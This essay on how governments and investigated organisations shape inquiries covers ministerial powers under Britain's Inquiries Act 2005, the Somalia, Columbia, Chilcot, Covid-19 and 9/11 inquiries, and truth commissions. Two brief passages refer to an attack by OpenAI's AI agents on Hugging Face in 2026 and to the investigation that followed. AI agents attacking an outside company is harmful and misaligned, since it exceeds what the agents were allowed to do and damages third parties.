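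In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. Reading this made no measurable difference to how much they blamed the minister (p = 0.95). If the appointment had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 95% of the time.

In the second experiment, participants read a verdict that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some read that the verdict came from a judge's inquiry, and others read the same wording attributed to a politician. They then rated how biased the verdict was on a ten-point scale, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed to measure credibility.

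| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticised the department |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-led inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 (minister) | 3.77 (opposition leader) |

The judge was much more credible than a politician when he criticised the department, but only slightly more credible when he cleared it. His verdict did not change how much people blamed the department and its minister any more than a politician's did. The sample was not representative of Britain, though weighting it by sex and voting intention did not change the main results.

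Participants may have believed the verdict they already agreed with, since they rated the critical one as more accurate whoever gave it. A story in which the department looked innocent might have produced a different pattern. But everyone who read about the inquiry also knew that the minister had appointed the judge. A judge who wanted to please the minister would have cleared the department, so participants had good reason to trust him more when he didn't. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it never varied who appointed the judge.

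The same ambiguity applies to Lord Hutton's inquiry into the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government weapons adviser. Commentators praised Hutton's independence during the hearings, then criticised him when his report largely cleared the government that had appointed him. A parliamentary committee later asked him whether he had gone from fearless investigator to "establishment lackey", and he said yes.

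Later research also gives limited support to the idea that an inquiry's form persuades people. *Form and Content* (2016), a national panel study of a crisis inquiry, found that the report's content consistently predicted whether people saw the findings as legitimate, while only some features of the inquiry's design did. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* reports four survey experiments in which American presidents gained no more approval by handing a decision to a commission than by acting alone. Those commissions dealt with policy rather than wrongdoing, so the comparison is loose.

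People can be fairly confident in inquiries in general and still reject a particular report. In a survey by Crest Advisory, a consultancy that works for inquiries, 64 per cent of the British public were at least somewhat confident that inquiries stay independent of the government. An experiment that varied who appointed the judge would show whether people are more likely to believe an exoneration when the appointment is made by an outsider. If they are, an investigated party that has done nothing wrong would benefit most from letting someone else choose the judge.

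## Who sets the scope, the deadline and the rules of publication

An inquiry with honest members can still fail to identify the people responsible if someone else decides what it may examine, when it must stop and how much of its report the public can read. In Britain, a government minister usually makes these decisions.

### The Inquiries Act 2005

Most major British public inquiries run under the *Inquiries Act 2005*. Section 5 makes the minister responsible for the terms of reference. The minister must consult the chair but does not need the chair's agreement, and can change the terms during the inquiry if the public interest seems to require it. Parliament is told about the terms and any changes but does not vote on them. The panel can use its compulsory powers only within the terms, so if the minister leaves a subject out, the panel cannot compel anyone to produce documents about it.

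Chairs often have more influence than the Act requires. The chair of the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths of mental health patients in Essex, considered 61 consultation responses before proposing terms to the minister, according to the inquiry's *Terms of Reference FAQs*. The minister still made the final decision.

Section 13 lets the minister suspend an inquiry for as long as the minister thinks necessary for another investigation or a court case to finish, even one that has not started. Suspension can be justified because public hearings can prejudice a trial. But the suspension can last until the minister sends a further notice, and the panel cannot use its powers in the meantime.

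Section 14 lets the minister end an inquiry on any date from the day of the notice. The minister must first consult the chair, and must give reasons and put them before Parliament, but the Act does not list acceptable grounds. If the inquiry ends early, the chair may still deliver a report but is no longer required to.

Under section 19 of the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can issue a restriction order, and the minister a restriction notice, to limit who attends hearings and which evidence becomes public. Both can rely on the public interest, which includes national security, international relations, the British economy and commercial secrets. The chair can cancel an order but not the minister's notice. Restrictions on disclosure last indefinitely unless they contain an end date or someone lifts them. The panel can still read the restricted evidence, but victims and the public may be unable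 to check whether it supports the findings.

Section 25 makes the minister responsible for publishing the report, unless the minister passes that responsibility to the chair. Whoever publishes the report must do so in full, except for material that the law protects or that they think the public interest requires them to withhold. The section sets no deadline and does not require the publisher to mark or explain any cuts.

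These powers have some limits. The panel may make recommendations even if its terms don't ask for any, and the courts can review a minister's decisions. The House of Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2022) lists limits on the government's discretion among the advantages of using the Act. A minister who sets up an inquiry outside the Act doesn't have to give Parliament reasons for closing it.

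### The Finucane case

The Act's best-known critics were concerned with the murder of Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor. The Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group, shot him in front of his family in February 1989. Peter Cory, a retired Canadian judge whom the British and Irish governments had asked to review the case, recommended a public inquiry in a 2004 report. The British government said it would first pass new legislation, which became the 2005 Act.

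Cory wrote that the Act would make a meaningful inquiry into the murder impossible. Lord Saville was then chairing the inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Derry in 1972. He told the government he would not sit on an inquiry in which a minister could issue restriction notices. The Finucane family refused to accept an inquiry on those terms.

The government argued in its defence that an inquiry into intelligence agents would inevitably handle secrets, and that ministers are responsible for national security. It also argued that private sessions were not new. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, over a third of notable inquiries in the previous fifteen years had restricted public access in some way.

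That defence justifies restrictions, but not a separate power for the minister to impose them. The chair can already restrict the same evidence on the same grounds, so a minister's notice matters most when the chair disagrees. A chair might underestimate the danger to an agent, but a right to appeal to a court would deal with that risk without giving the final say to the government whose agents are under suspicion.

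In 2019 the Supreme Court found that no investigation had yet met the standard of Article 2 of the European Convention, but it left the form of any further investigation to the government. In September 2024 the government announced a public inquiry under the same Act. It appointed a retired judge, Sir Gary Hickinbottom, as chair in June 2025, but the inquiry could not consider evidence until it had terms of reference. The family commented on a draft in November. Three months later Finucane's widow, Geraldine, was still asking for the terms, as The Independent reported in *Frustration at ‘continuing delay’ over public inquiry into Pat Finucane’s death* (2026). The government said it was working "expeditiously" with the chair.

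The minister published the terms in March 2026 with Hickinbottom's agreement, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *UK Government publishes Terms of Reference for Patrick Finucane Inquiry* (2026). The terms are broad, covering everyone involved in the murder and whether anyone could have prevented it, according to Belfast Media's *Geraldine Finucane welcomes publication of Terms of Reference for inquiry*. The inquiry began that June (The Irish Times, *Murder of solicitor Pat Finucane was ‘catastrophic for rule of law’*, 2026) and will examine how far the state protected or directed the killers (The Irish Times, *Pat Finucane inquiry to examine extent to which killers ‘protected or directed’*, 2026). So far the Act has delayed the family's inquiry more than it has narrowed it. The power that Cory and Saville objected to will matter most once secret evidence reaches the hearings.

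### How Canada cut short the Somalia Inquiry

In March 1993 Canadian soldiers on a UN mission in Somalia shot two Somalis who were running away, killing one, and beat a teenage prisoner to death. A military board of inquiry investigated, but it sat in private with narrow terms. The government decided this was not enough and in 1995 set up a public inquiry with three commissioners, chaired by a judge, Gilles Létourneau. Its terms included the army's leadership, what happened in Somalia and whether anyone had covered it up.

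The Somalia Inquiry started with the soldiers and worked up the chain of command. In April 1995 it ordered the Department of National Defence to hand over its documents. The department's liaison team first estimated about 7,000. The inquiry eventually received over 150,000 from across the government, but they arrived slowly, and officials had altered some military records and destroyed others. The inquiry's report, *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), accuses the team of a "tactical operation to delay or deny" disclosure.

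The commissioners asked to continue until at least the end of 1997. On 10 January, while Parliament was adjourned, the defence minister, Doug Young, announced that hearings had to stop around 31 March and that the report was due by 30 June.

By then the inquiry had finished examining the period before the troops left Canada and had covered most of what happened in Somalia, but it had only begun to question the department's leaders. It never heard all the relevant evidence from the people who had served as defence minister, deputy minister, chief of the defence staff and head of the military's legal service. It had to withdraw notices warning people of possible criticism, so it could describe failures in the system during and after the mission but could not blame individuals for them. It could not settle whether senior officials had covered up the killings, and it did not have time to hold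 hearings on whether mefloquine, an antimalarial drug, had contributed to the soldiers' violence.

Young maintained that everything Canadians needed to know about Somalia was already known. Government spokespeople added that the inquiry could have called senior leaders earlier. The commissioners replied that it would have been unfair to question leaders about a cover-up before establishing what they might have covered up. This order was reasonable, but it left the most powerful witnesses until last, when a deadline would protect them from questioning.

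The commissioners thought they would have finished in little more than two years without the trouble over documents, though they had an interest in saying so. If they were right, the government gave them about as much time as they would have needed with a cooperative department, so the deadline rewarded the department for not cooperating.

It is less clear that Jean Chrétien's Liberal cabinet was protecting itself, because the killings happened under the previous Conservative government. But the inquiry's terms also covered the official response up to November 1994, a year after the Liberals took office, and the government called an election for June 1997.

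The Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in cutting the inquiry short, though an appeal court later reversed the ruling. The government still controlled the scope, so it could make the work fit the deadline. Instead of giving the commissioners more time, it changed the terms of reference so that they had to report only on the period before the mission and could decide how much to say about the rest.

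The shortened inquiry still produced a harsh report. The commissioners called for a criminal investigation of the shooting and asked the government to consider perjury charges against senior officers, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Somalia Inquiry's Damning Report*.

### How the Columbia board got a new charter

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Ninety minutes after losing contact, NASA activated an investigation board under a plan it had drawn up after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. The plan assigned most seats by job title, mainly to military and transport safety officials. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, named a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chair.

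Because NASA had planned ahead, the board could hold its first meeting the next day. But this also meant that NASA had written the rules for an investigation of itself. The board had to follow NASA's standard procedures for investigating mishaps, and NASA officials handled its administration.

Members of Congress objected within days. On 6 February O'Keefe changed the charter so that Gehman could add members from outside NASA. The next day Congressman Bart Gordon wrote to President Bush that this was not enough, in a letter reproduced in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003). He and fifteen colleagues wanted a body closer to the presidential commission that had investigated *Challenger*. *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003) reports that O'Keefe then removed all references to NASA oversight or review and dropped the timetable.

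At a joint hearing on 12 February, Congressman Sherwood Boehlert accepted that O'Keefe and Gehman sincerely intended the board to be independent, but said that the "charter's words need to match everyone's intent now". The same day, O'Keefe removed any remaining requirement for Gehman to coordinate with NASA or await its approval, according to NASA's *Joint Congressional Hearing Results in Second Charter Amendment for Gehman Board* (2003).

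NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe signed the final version of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's charter on 18 February 2003. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists the changes the board had asked for. The board got its own staff, its own records and a budget under the chair's control. The chair could appoint new members, and he added five. Members who disagreed with the conclusions could publish a minority report. The final report would go to Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time, so NASA could not delay its release.

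In its account, the board gives most of the credit to its own requests and O'Keefe's cooperation. The board knew which rules would get in its way, but pressure from Congress probably mattered too, since Congress controlled NASA's budget and could have demanded a rival commission.

NASA still paid for the investigation and supplied hundreds of people to support it. The charter also barred the board from deciding who was culpable. But the board expanded its scope to the whole history of the shuttle programme at the request of congressional committees, and in its report it blamed NASA's organisational culture as well as the piece of foam that had damaged the wing.

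It helped that Congress questioned O'Keefe less than two weeks after the accident, before the board had lost much time or reached any conclusions that NASA might want to suppress. A convening authority's good faith is much harder to judge when it changes the rules after seeing where the evidence leads, as Canada's government did.

### The right of reply and the Iraq Inquiry

A right of reply protects the inquiry as well as the people it criticises, because someone who has had a fair chance to answer has less reason to go to court. The British call the process Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who sued over a critical government report on his business dealings in 1971. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, deciding that the inspectors did not have to show him their provisional conclusions.

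British inquiries nevertheless adopted the practice, and the rules made under the 2005 Act require it. Before an inquiry makes a significant criticism of someone in its report, it must send them a warning letter and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The rules do not specify how long they should have to respond.

The Iraq Inquiry is the usual example of a delayed report. Prime Minister Gordon Brown set it up in 2009, outside the Inquiries Act 2005, to examine Britain's part in the Iraq war. Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, chaired it. The inquiry finished its public hearings in February 2011 but did not publish its report until July 2016. In 2015 relatives of soldiers killed in the war threatened to sue unless Chilcot set a deadline for replies from the people he planned to criticise.

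Chilcot replied that the process was making the report more accurate because it had brought to light government documents the inquiry had never received. That is a strong argument for a right of reply, but the late disclosure is also a little alarming, since the government should have handed over those documents years earlier.

The replies took most of a year, so they explain only part of the delay. Chilcot had hoped to start sending the letters in 2013 but could not, because the government had not agreed to let him publish material from Cabinet discussions and from Tony Blair's exchanges with President George W. Bush. In 2014 they agreed that he could publish short quotations or summaries of the exchanges with Bush. The government's control over classified documents had delayed the report before most of the people facing criticism saw a draft.

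A short deadline can also cause trouble. South Africa's truth commission initially gave the ANC fifteen days to reply to its criticism, and ended up in court on the morning it was due to hand over its report. A fixed period based on the length of the criticism, with one extension for good cause, would be fairer. Replies that arrive after the deadline could go in an appendix, as Inkatha's objections eventually did.

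### Naming officers in El Salvador

El Salvador's civil war lasted from 1980 to 1992 and killed about 75,000 people. In April 1991 the government and the FMLN rebels agreed to create a truth commission that neither would control. The UN Secretary-General appointed its three members after consulting both sides. He chose Belisario Betancur, a former president of Colombia, Reinaldo Figueredo, a former foreign minister of Venezuela, and Thomas Buergenthal, an American judge and law professor. Under the agreement, the Secretary-General would publish the report, so neither side could legally block it.

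The commission started work in July 1992 and received complaints about more than 22,000 cases. Complainants blamed the army, the police and allied death squads in about 85 per cent of them, and the FMLN in about 5 per cent.

As publication approached, President Alfredo Cristiani's government pressed the commissioners and the UN to leave names out of the report. It argued that naming officers could provoke the army and endanger the peace. The fear had some basis, since the war had ended only a year earlier. But the officers whose possible reaction the government cited were also the ones with the most to lose from the report.

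The commissioners' report, *From Madness to Hope*, which the UN published on 15 March 1993, named more than 40 people. They included FMLN commanders and the defence minister, General René Emilio Ponce. The commission found that Ponce had ordered soldiers to kill a Jesuit priest, Ignacio Ellacuría, in 1989 and to leave no witnesses. The commissioners explained that both sides had told them to end impunity, and that keeping the names secret would strengthen it.

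The procedure was harder on the accused than South Africa's. The commission would not base a finding on a single witness, but it kept its witnesses' identities secret, so the accused could not confront them. Giving officers the names might have put the witnesses' lives at risk, but secrecy left a wrongly accused officer little chance to show that a witness was lying.

On 20 March, five days after publication, El Salvador's legislature passed a broad amnesty for crimes committed during the war. It stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016. The UN's control over publication ensured that the names came out, but it could not prevent the government from blocking prosecutions through the amnesty.

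### Better rules

Putting the terms of reference in a statute stops a minister from narrowing them later. South Africa's President could not remove a subject from the truth commission's mandate because Parliament had set that mandate in the Act. But a statute also makes mistakes hard to fix. A court overturned P. W. Botha's conviction for ignoring a subpoena because the commission's term had briefly lapsed. A statute also offers little protection if the investigated party controls the legislature that writes it. A workable compromise would let ministers widen the terms on their own but require a vote in parliament to narrow them.

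Someone outside the executive should decide on extensions, but not the inquiry alone, because it may never think it has done enough. Saville's Bloody Sunday Inquiry took twelve years. The Council of Inquiries that Williams proposes would advise Parliament on when to order an inquiry. It could also advise on deadlines, although Williams doesn't propose this. The Somalia case also suggests a simpler rule, which is to extend the deadline by any time lost to late documents from the investigated party, so that a department gains nothing by being slow.

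The report should be published automatically, either on a fixed date after the chair signs it or by sending it to everyone at once, as the Columbia board did. The 2005 Act already allows a minister to make the chair responsible for publishing. If this were the default, a minister could not hold a finished report until after an election.

Some redactions are necessary to protect informants, witnesses and live prosecutions, but every cut should be marked and explained. The black patch over the finding on De Klerk at least showed readers that something was missing. Readers can't see an unmarked cut, which may also change the meaning of the text around it. The same applies when a company has a right to redact, as OpenAI did in the outside investigation of its AI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in 2026. Readers can't easily judge even a reason such as "national security" or "commercially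 sensitive" without seeing the missing words, so a judge or another outsider who can read the full text should be able to overrule the cut.

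## How investigators get evidence that the investigated party holds

The investigated party usually holds the best evidence. Investigators need to keep records from disappearing, learn what exists, obtain it, check for gaps and protect the people who supply it. Compulsory powers help with all of this, but only to a limited extent, because a person who conceals a document is unlikely to face a penalty unless investigators already suspect that it exists. Negotiated access can be faster, and it sometimes provides material that a government would otherwise fight in court to keep secret. But the investigated party can set conditions, and investigators who object may have little to bargain with except publicity.

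### Preserving records and learning what exists

Announcing an investigation warns the people under suspicion. Heal Zimbabwe, a civil society group, opposed advertising investigations in advance because it would encourage perpetrators to destroy evidence and interfere with witnesses. It preferred the law in Nepal, which let the truth commission search places and seize documents without notice if it had good reason to think it would find evidence there. Well into its term, however, the commission had not begun to investigate victims' complaints, so the power had done little to help them.

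Most public inquiries can't take the investigated party by surprise. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced Britain's inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic in May 2021, but it was not formally set up until 28 June 2022. The Inquiries Act 2005 makes it a crime to intentionally suppress or conceal a relevant document, but only "during the course of an inquiry", so the offence probably did not cover the thirteen months in between.

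South Africa's security agencies destroyed many of their files before the truth commission was set up, and the CIA destroyed recordings of interrogations after the 9/11 Commission closed. A duty to keep records should therefore start with the incident and last for some years after the report. Investigators without compulsory powers do best to copy records early, since they can't easily enforce a promise to preserve them.

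Investigators also have to ask for documents they have never seen, so they must guess what the holder has. In *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry*, a dispute over the inquiry's powers, the High Court (Dingemans and Garnham, 2023) accepted that inquiries may "fish" for documents by making informed but speculative requests. Parties to a lawsuit have less freedom to do this. Fishing is harder when access is negotiated, because a holder who is free to refuse will usually want to know exactly what investigators are looking for.

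Investigators benefit from asking how an organisation works before they ask for its papers. In September 2022, the Covid inquiry began by asking the head of the civil service for a general statement and warning that it would probably want WhatsApp messages too. It sent more specific requests as its staff learned more.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry and the Cabinet Office

On 28 April 2023 the inquiry's chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, ordered the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, to produce WhatsApp messages from the phones of Johnson and an adviser, Henry Cook. The order also covered Johnson's diaries and 24 of his notebooks. It applied to material from January 2020 to February 2022 and allowed redactions only in the notebooks, and only for national security.

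By mid-June the Cabinet Office had supplied more than 3,000 documents without redactions, including minutes of Cabinet meetings. But it objected to handing over messages it considered "unambiguously irrelevant", which by its estimate made up roughly a third of the WhatsApp messages. Some were about one foreign country's incursions into another. The Act lets a chair demand only documents that "relate to a matter in question at the inquiry", and the department argued that an order certain to include unrelated material was unlawful. The argument had some basis in ordinary litigation, where parties may black out the irrelevant parts of a document.

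Hallett replied that this would give the holder the final decision on relevance, although the holder doesn't know all the lines of inquiry. The Cabinet Office had sent her unredacted copies of Cook's messages to show that its redactions were proper, but the copies supported her argument instead. She found that the department had blacked out a discussion between Johnson and his advisers about how the police enforced Covid rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard. The department then accepted that the discussion was relevant. Hallett also thought some messages about relations with the Scottish government were relevant, but she said the rest of the redacted material seemed irrelevant for the time being.

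So most of the redactions were probably reasonable, and nothing in the judgment suggests that officials were hiding evidence. But an honest official can misjudge what matters to someone else's investigation, and Hallett found the mistakes only because she could compare the two versions.

The High Court rejected the Cabinet Office's challenge on 6 July 2023. Dingemans and Garnham held that a chair may demand a whole class of documents even if some turn out to be irrelevant. If the holder objects to particular documents, the chair can examine them and must return any that do not relate to the inquiry. A holder who still disagrees can refuse to produce a document, at the risk of prosecution, and invite the chair to refer the question to the High Court, which then decides for itself. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to 51 weeks in prison, and only the chair can start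 a prosecution.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Notice* (2023) gave the Cabinet Office until 4pm on 10 July to comply. If it wanted to withhold anything, it had to submit unredacted and redacted copies by the same deadline, so Hallett would see the full text either way. The department said it would not appeal, according to Mondaq's *Divisional Court Rules in Favour of Covid-19 Inquiry Chair*. Johnson had already said he was willing to provide his material without redactions.

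The dispute took ten weeks from Hallett's order to the judgment. The Covid inquiry had time for that, but a commission with a fixed closing date might not, especially if the government appealed.

### The 9/11 Commission and the president's briefings

The US Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 and gave its ten members eighteen months, later extended by two, to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*, the commission issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and the City of New York. It settled all three disputes without going to court.

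The commission chose to negotiate for access to the President's Daily Brief, a secret intelligence summary prepared for the president and a few senior officials. The White House resisted for months, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified records. In November 2003 the two sides agreed that two commission representatives would check every item that matched the commission's request. A team of four would examine the most important items and report to the other members.

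The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the White House could also restrict the readers' note-taking and how much they told their colleagues. Some commissioners criticised the deal. Fox News' *Victims' Families Rip 9/11 Documents Deal* reports that relatives of the victims also criticised it, objecting that the White House would review the notes.

In *9/11 Panel*, the commission's leaders, Kean and Hamilton (2003), defended the agreement. They said nobody was editing the relevant articles, and the commission had never asked for briefings on unrelated subjects such as Kosovo or Colombia. They thought the realistic alternative to conditional access was no access, because they expected the White House to fight a subpoena to avoid a precedent, and the case might have outlasted the commission.

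Three commissioners and the executive director, Philip Zelikow, read the briefings in December but could not take their summaries away. The Los Angeles Times article *9/11 Panel Is Granted More Access to Data* reports that the other commissioners could not see these summaries until February 2004, when a new agreement let all ten read versions edited by the White House. According to the commission, the team of four eventually saw every item it had requested. The team wrote a 7,000-word report and briefed all the commissioners for more than three hours. The commissioners also received the full text of the 6 August 2001 item about the threat of al-Qaeda attacks on the United States.

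In Government Executive's *9/11 commission sets precedent for executive privilege challenges* (2004), Daniel Marcus, the commission's general counsel, explained how it had argued for access. The commission said that the briefings contained facts rather than advice, that mid-level analysts wrote them, and that several officials saw them. It also said that it did not intend to publish them, but its final report quoted some of them directly. A future White House might cite this when another commission offers the same assurance.

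Kean and Hamilton were defending their own deal, but they were probably right about the risk of litigation, since they had about six months left when they made the agreement. The limit on readers was the weaker part of the deal. The *Four Part Statement* (2004) from the Family Steering Committee, a group of victims' relatives, argued that all ten commissioners should have full access. All ten had the necessary security clearances. Limiting access to four people may have reduced the risk of leaks, but it also meant that seven commissioners had to judge the government's conduct partly from a summary the government had edited.

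### The recordings the CIA did not disclose

Even generous access leaves investigators unsure whether they have everything. To learn what captured al-Qaeda members had told the CIA, the 9/11 Commission asked in June 2003 for all intelligence reports from the interrogations of forty named people, and it later added another 78. It also asked agencies to identify anything they were withholding.

The CIA supplied many reports, but the commission's staff found them less detailed than expected. In October the staff sent dozens of follow-up questions about the translations, the wording of the questions and the detainees' credibility, but the replies were mostly general. The commission then asked to question seven detainees itself, or at least to watch through one-way glass while interrogators asked its questions. CIA director George Tenet refused direct access, saying it might disrupt the interrogations.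 In January 2004 the commission accepted a compromise in which officials put its written questions to detainees and passed back the answers. In June the CIA confirmed that it had taken all reasonable steps to find the documents the commission had formally requested, and that it had produced them or made them available.

In December 2007 the press reported that the CIA had recorded hundreds of hours of interrogations and destroyed the recordings in 2005. Zelikow (2007), in *Interrogations and Recordings*, reviewed the 9/11 Commission's files and found no sign that any official had mentioned the recordings. A CIA spokesman told CBS News that the agency had kept the tapes while the commission was active in case the commission asked about them.

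This defence depends on the difference between a report and a recording. The commission had asked for reports, and the CIA's final assurance covered documents that matched the formal requests, so read narrowly it might have been true. But the commission had also asked how interrogators put their questions and how credible the answers were, and recordings would have been the obvious way to find out. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice-chair, had told Tenet that the CIA should provide relevant documents even if the commission had not specifically asked for them. Zelikow did not accuse anyone of a crime, because he lacked the information to judge whether anyone had knowingly concealed the recordings.

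A subpoena for the same reports would have left the same gap. Investigators could have asked directly whether audio or video recordings existed, and required the person responsible for them to answer under oath. They can also ask lower-ranking people, such as technicians and interpreters, who might remember a camera in the room. Compulsory powers are useful here because those people may be forbidden to talk voluntarily.

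### Getting perpetrators to testify

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission learned more from perpetrators by offering amnesty than by issuing subpoenas. Political scientist Kelebogile Zvobgo has compared the South African commission with those in Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste.

Zvobgo identified eighteen truth commissions that countries had set up within about three years of a transition to peace or democracy. Perpetrators took part in seven of them. The three case studies examined four features that might encourage perpetrators to take part: amnesty, subpoena powers, an agreement between the two sides of the conflict, and a spiritual framework that gave confession some meaning. None of the four was essential, but perpetrators might stay away if there was neither a strong agreement between the parties nor a spiritual framework that mattered to them, whatever legal powers the commission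 had.

Without the right conditions, the same feature could have no effect or even keep people away. In Sierra Leone, where a war crimes court was operating alongside the commission, one former rebel commander wondered whether the commission was "just a trick" between the two bodies, and a subpoena would probably not have reassured him.

Zvobgo's comparison helps explain why perpetrators come forward, but it can't be used to estimate how many more would testify if a commission gained subpoena powers. Perpetrators participated in all three cases, so the comparison includes no commission where the same features failed completely. The commissions also dealt with different kinds of perpetrators. Timor-Leste's reconciliation process admitted only people who had committed minor crimes, such as theft and arson, whereas South Africa's applicants included a former government minister. People who committed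 minor crimes probably need different incentives to confess than people who ordered bombings.

Religious or traditional ideas of reconciliation are unlikely to move an engineer or a civil servant in the same way. A subpoena may help employees who want to talk but fear their employer, because they can say they had no choice. They don't have that excuse when access is negotiated. If the organisation chooses which employees investigators may interview, it will also know who talked.

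### North Korea and investigation without consent

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council created a commission to investigate abuses in North Korea. North Korea rejected the inquiry "totally and categorically" and never let the commission in. The commission could not compel anyone inside the country to cooperate. According to the detailed findings published by the Council, the commission wrote to the government repeatedly, including a letter to the supreme leader, Kim Jong-un, and offered to visit. It also asked China for access to the border areas where many North Koreans flee, and China refused.

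The commission investigating North Korea turned to people who had escaped the country. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission conducted over 240 confidential interviews. Kirby (2014), who chaired the commission, counted public oral testimony and a transparent method among his main lessons from the inquiry. The commission put recordings and transcripts online so that others could judge the witnesses. It also invited North Korea to attend most of the hearings and ask questions, but got no reply.

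Commercial satellite images helped confirm the existence of four political prison camps. The commission asked governments with better satellites for sharper images, but they did not supply them. Investigators also used secretly recorded videos and photographs if they could authenticate them.

The commission used a "reasonable grounds" standard of proof, which is lower than the standard for a criminal indictment. It needed a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened. For an individual incident, the commission generally wanted one credible first-hand source and independent support from at least one other credible source.

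The commission's evidence on North Korea had a clear bias. At most 30,000 potential first-hand witnesses had left the country, mainly from provinces near China, and most of those who cooperated disliked the government. Escapees often took a long time to reach safety and agree to talk, so the commission could not confirm many of the most recent allegations. It tried to compensate by reading North Korea's public reports to UN bodies. These methods were enough to establish that prison camps existed and that abuses followed a pattern, but they were less suited to measuring how common an abuse was nationwide.

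Protecting witnesses also meant giving up evidence. The commission generally let people testify in public only if they had no close family left in North Korea. It turned away some willing witnesses because the authorities might punish their relatives, and it did not pursue offers to contact people inside the country by mobile phone. Some witnesses used pseudonyms or covered their faces. Others spoke only in private, and the report left out places and dates that might identify them.

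Before publication, the commission sent North Korea its complete findings and invited corrections. The government did not respond to the draft, but it called the findings lies and fabrications, according to UN Geneva (2014).

### When refusal counts against the investigated party

An adverse inference is a conclusion that someone is withholding evidence because it would hurt them. The North Korea commission used the idea cautiously. Where evidence already met its standard of proof, the commission drew conclusions "more comfortably" because the government had declined repeated chances to answer, but it did not treat the refusal as proof of any particular abuse.

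That caution makes sense, because a refusal is evidence of guilt only if guilty parties are more likely to refuse than innocent ones. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that an agency covered up a killing. If 80 per cent of guilty agencies would refuse to hand over the file, but only 40 per cent of innocent ones would, a refusal raises the chance of a cover-up to 67 per cent. If both kinds would always refuse, the chance stays at 50 per cent. North Korea rejected the whole inquiry before anyone asked about a particular camp, so its refusal was very weak evidence of whether that camp existed.

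An inference from missing evidence is more reasonable when the investigated party clearly has the evidence, understands the request, has had time to comply and gives no good reason for refusing. The European Court's presumption about deaths in custody rests on a similar idea. Even then, investigators should conclude only what the missing evidence supports. The CIA's silence about its recordings is a good reason to distrust its assurance that it had produced everything, but it doesn't show that the recordings contradicted the written reports.

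Some failures to produce evidence should not count against the holder at all. The holder may have lost the record innocently, or a foreign law may forbid disclosure. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, people can withhold any document that a civil court would let them withhold, such as confidential advice from their lawyers. That right would offer little protection if using it counted as evidence of guilt. Silence should not count against a witness who is protecting a relative from reprisals either.

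### Secrecy and access

Governments and companies often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Revealing how an agency learned something can endanger its source, and publishing a company's designs can help its competitors. Private messages may contain medical or family details unrelated to the inquiry. But these are stronger reasons to restrict what the public sees than to keep documents from a few investigators who face penalties for leaking them.

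The 9/11 Commission's nearly 80 staff all had the security clearances they needed. Cleared investigators can question witnesses in closed hearings and read documents at the holder's premises without taking copies. But the government usually grants the clearances, so it can delay an inquiry into itself by processing them slowly. A company can also ask investigators to sign confidentiality agreements and exclude anyone who works for a competitor. When a company invites investigators in, as OpenAI did after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it can decide how much they see and what they may repeat.

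The Covid inquiry's procedure for redactions is better because it separates what the inquiry can see from what it discloses to others. The holder sends the inquiry an unredacted copy, and the inquiry's lawyers decide what is relevant and make the redactions. They then show the result to the holder, who can ask for further cuts before the document goes to the other participants. Sensitive material gets two checks, but the holder can't hide a passage from the inquiry by calling it irrelevant.

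Giving investigators access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will ever see it. Before it closed, the 9/11 Commission asked for the widest possible release of its records, but it had no power to declassify them. Its 7,000-word summary of the president's briefings was still top secret in February 2026, according to *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) by the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing such records. The board wrote to President Trump about the summary that June, and an appeals panel is now reviewing it. An inquiry that negotiates access to secret documents should also negotiate a date for reviewing them for release and name someone outside the agency that holds them to decide.

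## Joint commissions formed by the states concerned

The UN commission on North Korea was independent of the government it investigated but could not enter the country. A joint commission is less independent, because the states whose conduct is at issue name some or all of its members, but this makes those states more likely to open their files and send officials to testify.

States have formed joint commissions partly because national inquiries rarely convince anyone abroad. After the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana in 1898, an American board and a Spanish board each investigated it and reached different conclusions.

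### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan and sent its Baltic fleet to the Far East. The fleet's commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received reports that Japanese torpedo boats might attack him in European waters. On the night of 21 October his ships came upon about thirty British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a North Sea fishing ground, and fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*.

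According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, France suggested an international commission, and Britain and Russia agreed. Under the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904), Britain and Russia would each supply a senior naval officer, and France and the United States would each choose one of their own. Those four would choose a fifth member, and if they could not agree, the Emperor of Austria would choose. The fifth member was an Austro-Hungarian admiral, Baron Hermann von Spaun.

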